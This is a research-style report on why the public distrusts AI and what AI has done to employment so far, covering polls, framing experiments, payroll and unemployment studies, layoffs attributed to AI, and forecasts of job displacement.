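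In both Britain and Japan, each extra point of trust in government went with about 0.12 points more trust in AI, after the researchers allowed for age, education, political views, fear of AI and several other things. On average, a person who rated the government 6 would rate AI about half a point higher than a similar person who rated the government 2. Trust in scientists was more strongly linked to trust in AI in Japan (0.25 points) than in Britain (0.09). People with university degrees trusted AI slightly less than others with similar attitudes, which also counts against the idea that distrust comes from ignorance.

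These links explain differences between individuals much better than the difference between the two countries. Average trust in AI was 3.4 in Japan and 2.5 in Britain. But the British trusted scientists and other people more than the Japanese did, and the government only somewhat less. Applied to these differences, the study's own estimates imply that the British should have trusted AI about as much as the Japanese, or slightly more.

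The study also collected data at only one point in time, so the influence could run in the other direction. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) describes experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Those who read that AI replaces labour reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy than those who read that it creates work. So beliefs about AI can affect trust in the political system. The experiments compared the two messages only with each other, so they don't show whether the first lowered trust or the second raised it.

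Despite their distrust of government, Americans seem to want it to regulate AI. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate it.

### Are people protecting their own jobs?

An economist might explain opposition to AI without referring to trust. AI does some people's work more cheaply than they can, and the profits go to its owners, so people who depend on wages have a clear reason to oppose it, whatever they think of the chief executives.

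In the Quinnipiac data, white-collar workers were more worried about their own jobs than blue-collar workers but also more optimistic about AI, which suggests that distrust doesn't simply follow from fear for one's own job. Thirty-two per cent of white-collar workers were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. But 43% of white-collar workers expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 32% of blue-collar workers. Both gaps are only slightly larger than sampling error. White-collar workers are also far more likely to use AI at work (49% against 18%), so its usefulness may outweigh the threat for many of them.

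Pickering and colleagues also found no sign that workers who thought AI would replace their job trusted it less. In Britain, these workers trusted it about as much as others did, and in Japan they trusted it slightly more. The researchers suggest that people in Japan may see automation as necessary because the population is ageing and labour is short.

Differences by income give the economic explanation more support. Among Americans in households earning over $200,000, 52% expected more good than harm from AI, compared with 26% among those earning under $50,000. People with high incomes are more likely to own shares and have savings, and they may expect to be better off overall even if their jobs change. But they are also better educated on average and use AI more, which may explain the difference instead.

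Fear for one's own job is also separate from fear for society. *What is Work For?* (2026) sorted 6,224 people by what they value in work. Those who saw work mainly as a transaction were the most anxious about AI overall and about its effects on society. Those who valued status worried a good deal about their own jobs but less about society. Narrow self-interest explains who worries about being replaced much better than it explains who distrusts AI.

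### Do warnings frighten people?

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Few industries have warned the public about their own products in this way. Most people learn about AI's larger dangers only from the news, so the statement may have contributed to the jump in concern that Pew recorded between December 2022 and August 2023. But ChatGPT also became famous during those months. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a similar question, whether talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and considers it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm.

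Experiments avoid the problem of timing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants from an online panel in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

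Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. So the press can make people more fearful, but only modestly per reading. Every group in the third experiment still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

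The experiments mainly tested an argument that critics of the industry often make. These critics say that attention is limited, so an executive who speaks gravely about extinction in 20 years can look responsible while avoiding rules on the harm the company's products do now. If that worked on the public, people who read about extinction should have cared less about immediate harms. The one sign of this came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance.

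This is fairly good evidence that a reader can worry about both, but it isn't evidence about legislatures, which have to divide limited time between bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

Forecasts of automation seem to have even less effect than headlines about catastrophe. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group got no date. Worry about losing a job rose modestly across the three groups combined, and support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed.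 Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own, even though it described the most distant threat. The researchers suspect that readers found that date more believable.

Beliefs about automation, which Menon and Zhang call stubborn, have changed over a longer period. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026. Reading one short text in a survey is very different from hearing about AI for a year from friends, employers and newspapers, so small effects in these experiments can't rule out a large effect of the news as a whole.

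The experiment by Battiston and colleagues is the largest of the group, with 11,418 participants in three countries in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an invented politician's speech that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, or to read no speech. Among those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 points, and even the balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The pessimistic speech therefore had more than twice the effect of the optimistic one, although the experiment measured demand for policy rather than distrust.

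*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. If executives have frightened the public, their remarks about employment probably contributed more than their remarks about extinction.

### Who gets to decide

People may dislike AI making decisions about them even when they have no complaint about the quality of its decisions. A bank customer who is refused a loan wants someone to argue with, and there is no one if a machine made the decision, even if it was correct. If this is right, people can be happy to use AI as a tool and still object to it having authority over them, which would explain why use and distrust rise together.

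Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* states its finding in its title. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of Americans said they would not want a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule. Even if AI were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, only 3% would want to rely on AI alone, while 14% would want a human alone and 81% would want both.

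The scan question comes close to testing whether people object to AI itself, because it largely removes the worry that AI might be wrong more often. But a patient who cared only about accuracy could still sensibly ask for both a human and an AI reader, since each may catch mistakes the other would miss. The 14% who would take the less accurate human alone are clearer evidence of an objection to AI itself.

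*Beyond Positive Response Rates* reports that European opinion of AI in the workplace also varies with how much authority the AI gets. Even a fairly mild use, gathering extra information about job applicants, divided people, with 43% positive and 50% negative. Trust also varies with the stakes. Economics Observatory, using YouGov data from December 2025, found that 15% of Americans trusted AI in financial services and 48% had little or no trust in it, while trust and distrust were equal in leisure and entertainment. Stakes and control are hard to separate, because people usually most want to keep control of decisions when they have the most to lose.

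Dong, Conway and colleagues propose in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* that people fear AI in an occupation when they think the work requires psychological traits that AI lacks. Someone who believes that a judge must be able to feel mercy will fear an AI judge, even if its sentences are consistent. This theory predicts which uses people will reject. It also implies that engineers can do little to reduce the fear, since a more accurate system would still lack the trait.

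### Why are AI experts so much more hopeful?

A Pew report published in 2025 compared 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts, most of whom had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Sixty-four per cent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts.

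Experts probably know better than the public what AI can do, and in 2024 many of them would have foreseen its progress in mathematics and programming more clearly. But the question was about AI's effect on the country, which depends on employers, laws and the distribution of profits as much as on the software. People who design neural networks have no special training in those subjects.

Many experts earn good salaries from AI, which probably affects how they see its future. Pew found that experts at private companies were considerably more confident than those at universities that companies would develop AI responsibly. Self-interest could explain this difference, but people who distrust companies may also choose to stay at universities.

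Values or experience must also account for some of the gap, because experts disagree among themselves in ways that technical knowledge can't easily explain. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. People outside the industry may also be judging different things. The podcast host Robert Wiblin contrasts Silicon Valley's mood with the anxiety of parents who fear that AI will make their children lose curiosity and critical thinking. An expert could agree that this may happen and still call the overall effect positive because of benefits such as new medicines.

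Experts' knowledge of AI makes them more hopeful than the public about the technology, but not much more trusting of the companies that develop it. Fifty-nine per cent of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

### A communication failure or a reasonable judgement?

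Some people think the public distrusts AI mostly because the industry has explained itself badly. The title of Tangermann (2026), *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, describes the problem this way. The strongest version of the argument is that AI already helps hundreds of millions of people, but few of them know how it works, and its makers are best known for saying that it may take people's jobs or kill them. On this view, a better account of the benefits would bring public opinion closer to the facts.

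Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found 46% of Americans favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier, as people heard a mix of good and bad news. With about 1,000 interviews in each poll, the six-point fall in unfavourable views would be slightly larger than sampling error. One month's change does not establish a trend, but it suggests that the public has not made up its mind about AI.

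The opposing view is that people understand the situation well enough. They see companies with enormous sums at stake and few legal limits, and they withhold their trust until something changes. Roser leans toward this view, writing that the industry must take the public's concerns much more seriously if it wants to earn trust. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes people on both sides of the Atlantic as distrusting both the technology and the executives who promote it.

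The evidence so far supports this second view when it comes to distrust of the companies. Experts distrust them about as much as the public does, so ignorance can't be the main reason, and becoming more familiar with AI doesn't seem to make people think better of its leaders. The first view fits attitudes to the technology itself better, since misconceptions about it are common and users are more favourable. Even there, the optimistic speech in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues had only a small effect on the demand for intervention.

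Most current polls can't establish why people distrust AI. In November, for instance, YouGov asked about the leaders of major AI companies in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). A low rating could mean that people think these leaders are dishonest, incompetent, or honest but under pressure from investors. A clear explanation might correct a mistaken belief about competence, but it wouldn't reduce the pressure from investors.

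A more useful experiment would give one random group a clear account of what AI can do for them and another group evidence that a company has changed its behaviour against its own interests, such as by letting outside inspectors block a product's release. The first group should become more trusting if people distrust AI because its benefits have been poorly explained. If they distrust the people in charge of it, the second group should become more trusting and the first should hardly change. Researchers could also test this outside the laboratory by tracking trust in each company separately, before and after its advertising campaigns, its scandals and any promises it keeps against its own interests.

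## What has AI done to employment so far?

In the US, 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. According to McClain and Park, the share of adults expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10% over the same period, and only 5% expected more jobs in either year. Even among adults aged 65 and over, the least pessimistic age group, 63% now expect fewer jobs.

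Nobody can check a 20-year forecast yet, but employment records should show whether large losses have begun. As of late 2026, there is no sign of a general loss of jobs. Young people seem to be having more trouble getting into the kinds of office work that AI does well, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### The national figures

Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 and has been below 5% since September 2021, according to official figures in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). In the autumn, Berger (2026) wrote in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the labour market's recovery had regained some momentum after a pause of a few months.

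Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, look for AI's effects in the mix of occupations. They argue in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if chatbots were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs at greatest risk. They found a broadly stable labour market over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

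The Yale result is good evidence against mass displacement, the loss of many jobs to machines. It is weaker evidence against smaller effects, because the national mix of occupations barely changes when, for example, a company stops hiring junior programmers but keeps its senior ones.

Unemployment rates show a similar pattern. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) found that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed. Some people have also continued to find new jobs in exposed occupations. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) found that men's employment grew faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, mostly because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

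### Separating AI from everything else

The timing of ChatGPT's release makes its effect on employment hard for economists to measure. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were starting to cut back. Either change could have reduced office hiring even without AI.

One way to look for an effect is to extend an old trend and see how far employment has fallen below it. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, did this in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their results. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million more than there are now. White-collar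 employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumption that earlier growth would have continued, and the researchers caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Their data on job postings are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

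Most studies rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or help with, and then compare how employment changes in the more and less exposed groups. High exposure does not mean that jobs will disappear, since help from AI may make workers more valuable to employers.

The comparison removes the effect of anything that hits all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown, but not of things that hit exposed occupations harder for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers therefore check whether the groups followed the same trend before ChatGPT, and whether the gap remains when they compare occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates. They can also look at older workers in the same occupations. If high interest rates had reduced the demand for programmers, demand for experienced programmers should have fallen too.

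### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), found no widespread displacement. It used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

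Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and rose by about 10% in the rest. The economists therefore put the shortfall in the exposed occupations at 19%, compared with what employment would have been if it had also grown by about 10%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

News stories have given several figures for this study, and not all of them are comparable. The 13% and 16% in earlier versions came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. By the simpler measure, the shortfall grew by four points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Comparing the earlier 13% with the 19% would wrongly put the growth at six points.

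Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and that rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Changes in base pay differed little between more and less exposed occupations, though the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but was flat or rising in those where people mostly work through tasks with it. The link between automation and lower employment was strongest at ages 22 to 25 and close to zero among workers over 50. This may be because AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, while older workers also know things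 they could only have learned on the job. The economists suggest this explanation but have not shown that it is correct.

They then tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows how much employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018. The margins of error are for 95% confidence, calculated from the study's standard errors.

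| Differences between occupations taken into account | Relative fall (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Whether the work can be done remotely | 17.3 | ±8 |
| How often job advertisements offer remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | ±10 |
| Interest rates, remote job advertisements and degrees together | 8.0 | ±11 |

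Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates predates 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the remainder could be due to chance. This result is hard to interpret because education and exposure to AI overlap so much: in the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% college graduates. If AI replaces people by doing what they learned at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figure is better. The economists treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

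The end of the pandemic boom explains only part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, and by November 2022 exposed occupations were roughly back to their 2018–2019 position. A simple return to normal should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

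A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In the government's large American Community Survey, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a range from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. The gap in ADP's payroll sample over a comparable period is 13.2 points, well outside that range. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and includes hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. Small firms may have hired some of the young people whom large ones turned away.

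The 19% shortfall therefore describes young workers at a particular set of firms and can't be applied to the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated how much of the shortfall AI caused.

### What happened to the graduates of 2026?

New graduates are a good group to check for an effect, because most need to find a job and many start with routine office tasks. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing higher unemployment among young recent graduates than among all workers.

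*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests whether employment among recent graduates got worse in the summer of 2026. It uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. It also compares recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree.

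Fairlie and Wu found no spike in graduates' unemployment in 2026. It followed its usual pattern, rising in June and then starting to fall, and it did not increase significantly relative to either comparison group. The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have not searched in the past four weeks. Including them raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but 2026 still did not stand out from other years.

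Their result is evidence against the sudden collapse in graduate employment that some business leaders had predicted for this summer. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline. If AI was already making it harder to find work in 2023, 2024 and 2025, comparing this summer with those summers would miss part of the effect. Surveys also reach few people in such a narrow group, so a moderate rise in unemployment might not be statistically significant.

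A graduate who can't get an office job may take a worse job instead, and so not be counted as unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found signs of this. Among graduates whose college subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. If these findings are right, AI could be hurting young people's careers while having little effect on the unemployment rate.

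Remote work is the main rival explanation. According to a New York Fed study reported in AP's *Young and unemployed?* (2026), it is the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates, because firms with staff at home are more reluctant to hire inexperienced people. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence of a link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026. In the payroll data, however, allowing for remote work barely reduced the gap. A job that someone can do from home on a laptop is often one that a chatbot can help with, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

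AI could also harm young people's job prospects by raising employers' requirements, even without replacing anyone. In a study described by CIO Dive, the economists Rodgers and Kassens linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to growing demand for the skills that AI jobs require.

### How unemployment can rise without layoffs

Layoffs make the news, but unemployment also rises when people who are out of work take longer to find it. Suppose that each month a share s of workers lose their jobs, and a share f of unemployed people find one. Economists call f the job-finding rate. If u is the unemployment rate, then s(1 − u) of the labour force become unemployed each month and fu of it leave unemployment. The rate settles when these flows are equal, which gives

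u = s/(s + f)

The figures below are illustrative and are not measurements of the American economy.

| Monthly rate of losing work (s) | Job-finding rate (f) | Unemployment | Average time out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 3.8% | 4 months |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 5 months |
| 0.8% | 20% | 3.8% | 5 months |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 11 months |

In the second row, unemployment is a percentage point higher than in the first, although people lose jobs at the same rate. For unemployment to reach 10% with the job-loss rate unchanged, the job-finding rate would have to fall from 25% to 9%. In the third row, both rates are a fifth lower than in the first, and unemployment is unchanged. Workers in that economy are less likely to lose their jobs, but unemployed people take longer to find one. This roughly describes what economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market.

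With s at 1% and f at 20%, unemployment moves about three-quarters of the way to its new level in six months. So if job finding had collapsed a year or two ago, the effect would be visible in the unemployment rate by now.

Several of the Federal Reserve's regional banks have looked for effects of AI in these flows. At the Cleveland bank, Kaymak (2026) found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, as in the second row of the table, but were not losing their jobs any faster.

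Borovičková and Macaluso, two economists at the Richmond bank, estimated how much this matters for the whole country. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), they traced the recent rise in unemployment almost entirely to people leaving unemployment more slowly. In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they grouped workers by their exposure to AI and by how steadily they usually work, and measured each group's contribution to that slowdown between July 2023 and March 2026.

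Job finding fell most among people who usually work steadily and are in highly exposed occupations, but they make up a small part of the unemployed. They account for at most about a third of the total slowdown, while workers in less exposed occupations account for roughly half. In the illustrative example, where job finding falls from 25% to 20%, a third of that fall would raise unemployment from 3.8% to about 4.1%.

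AI's effect could be larger than this third. Office workers who give up on office jobs may compete with others for work in shops or warehouses, and the method would count the harm to those others as unrelated to AI. The estimate could also be too high, because something other than AI may have hurt the same occupations. The exposure scores are from 2020, before chatbots became popular, so they may put some occupations in the wrong group.

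The formula also assumes that everyone who is not working has lost a job and is looking for another, but many students go straight from college to work without ever counting as unemployed. An analysis by the Dallas Fed attributed lower employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI mainly to fewer people moving directly into work from outside the workforce, rather than to layoffs or slow job finding among the unemployed. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), also from the Dallas Fed, reports evidence that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

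People out of work for six months or more also make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic in most age and education groups, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026). College graduates are still less likely than others to be unemployed that long, but the gap is shrinking. The rate of long-term unemployment has been stable since August 2025.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

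The figures that get the most attention come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts that American employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October and 71,321 a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They attributed 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to a summary of the report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

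AI's share of announced job cuts has risen partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Total cuts for the first 11 months were 41% lower than a year earlier. Based on these percentages, AI accounted for about 5% of announced cuts in 2025, and cuts for all other reasons have since fallen by about half. Some employers may also now be blaming AI for cuts they would have explained differently a year ago.

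Companies have reason to blame AI for job cuts, because investors tend to prefer news of automation to news of weak sales. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing, arguing that before December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. He invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in that view. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast say that a company's plan should name the work that AI will change.

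The count also consists of announcements, some of which are for cuts planned years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. A few large companies can greatly change a month's total, and the November figure for AI was more than 16 times October's. The count can also be too low, since employers don't have to name AI as the reason for job cuts, and those that simply stop hiring have no cuts to announce.

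Even at face value, the numbers are small for the US economy, averaging about 13,000 AI-related job cuts a month in 2026. If 1% of the country's roughly 160 million workers lost work each month, as in the illustrative example, that would be 1.6 million people. The cuts attributed to AI would be less than 1% of that total.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The payroll study counts young people in exposed jobs, while Fairlie and Wu count graduates with no job. If a graduate who would once have become a junior analyst now works in a restaurant, the number of young people in exposed jobs falls, but the number of jobless graduates does not change. Both results can therefore be right, and the Census Bureau's finding on lower earnings suggests that some graduates have ended up in other work in this way.

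The results also depend on the comparison group. The Cleveland study found that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations, while the Stanford institute found a slightly larger rise in the least exposed ones. But the least exposed occupations include many in construction, which slows when interest rates rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Higher rates may therefore have raised unemployment among the least exposed workers and hidden a rise that AI caused among the most exposed.

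Other conflicts are harder to resolve. The Cleveland study identifies slow job finding among the unemployed as the problem, but the Dallas analysis concludes that this was not the main problem for young people. Both may be partly right because the Cleveland study covers workers of all ages, although it found the largest effect among young workers. The difference between the payroll records and the national survey also remains unexplained. Some of it must come from the kinds of firm that use ADP, but nobody has shown how much.

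The studies agree most about layoffs. The payroll, Cleveland and Dallas studies all looked for a rise in job losses among exposed workers, and none found that such a rise explained its results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one exception, a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California. Most of the evidence of harm concerns hiring. Employers have hired fewer young people in exposed occupations, and AI is probably one of the causes, along with remote work and perhaps the pandemic's effect on education.

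AI's effect on total unemployment has been small, because the group that has clearly lost work is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. The shortfall in those jobs is at most about 1.2% of all employment in the sample. That would be a lot of people if they had all become unemployed, but growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, or less than 0.2% of the sample's workforce.

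## Could AI still bring mass unemployment and mass poverty?

Economists have measured only small effects from AI so far, but its effects over the next ten or twenty years could be different. Forecasts for that period are easy to misread because "AI will take jobs" can mean three things, none of which implies the next: that many people will have to change jobs, that many will stay out of work for years, or that many will become poor.

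### Changing jobs, staying jobless and becoming poor

Large numbers of people lose their jobs even in good years. Joseph Briggs, who leads the global economics team in Goldman Sachs's research division, said on a podcast from the bank that about 30 million American jobs appear each year and 29 million disappear. Most of these people must find other work fairly soon, or unemployment would be far above 4%.

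AI could add to this turnover without causing lasting mass unemployment. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) predicts falling wages and costly moves for many workers. But he is reasonably confident that AI won't cause unemployment as severe as that of 2009–13 for longer than that slump lasted. Even a short spell without work can do lasting harm. In *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Goldman's warning that displaced workers could suffer for years, although recent graduates may cope better than others.

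People can also become poorer without losing their jobs. On the Goldman podcast, Neil Thompson of MIT gave the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of their work, which was knowing the streets. Far more people could then drive for a living, and pay fell.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) treats these outcomes separately in 30-year scenarios for the United States. In one, nobody loses work, but all the extra income goes to the richest fifth. In the harshest, 6% fewer people work, and the extra income goes only to owners of capital in the richest fifth. Even then, unemployment rises by only two percentage points, because most of those no longer working have stopped looking for a job. The economists do not assign probabilities to these scenarios.

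### The forecasts and the forecasters

In the best-known forecast, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast could still come true, but unemployment was near 4% after the first year.

Mass unemployment would require an enormous change in the labour market. If a fifth of unemployed people find work each month, the formula in the previous section gives an unemployment rate of 10% when 2.2% of workers lose their jobs every month, and 20% when 5% do. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a layoff rate of 1% for September. Unemployment could also reach these levels with fewer layoffs if hiring collapsed.

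Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that in May 2026 Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Amodei suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% may expand to fill people's time and make them ten times as productive. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the economy more. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss that might be intrinsic to the technology. He gave no unemployment rate, which makes this forecast much harder to prove wrong.

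However, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*).

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers, about 15 million people, over ten years. In January the bank's estimate was 6% to 7%, according to Fortune (2026). Both figures assume that AI will raise productivity by 15%, so the increase must come from a higher estimate of how many jobs are lost for each percentage point of productivity growth. This is a large revision for an estimate that economists base on historical data.

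Spread evenly over ten years, Goldman's 15 million displaced workers would add 125,000 layoffs a month, or about 8%, to September's 1.6 million. Briggs expects this to raise unemployment by less than one percentage point in any year, and expects new jobs to absorb these workers eventually. But he finds that automation speeds up in downturns. The number of routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs in one 18-month recession, there would be over 400,000 extra layoffs a month while few employers were hiring.

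McKinsey, the consulting firm, projects that 6 to 16 million Americans may need to change occupation by 2035, which is about 7% of employees at the midpoint. In 2023 it forecast that 12 million would need to do so by 2030, because of AI and several other factors (Fortune, 2023). Neither forecast predicts that these people will stay jobless.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
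| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, 10–20% unemployment | 1–5 years |
| Goldman Sachs | October 2026 | Up to 9% of workers displaced, most later re-employed | 10 years |
| McKinsey | 2026 | 6–16 million Americans may need a new occupation | By 2035 |
| Daron Acemoglu, MIT economist | 2026 | Net job losses of less than 2–4% | 5 years |

Acemoglu expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of AI that helps them.

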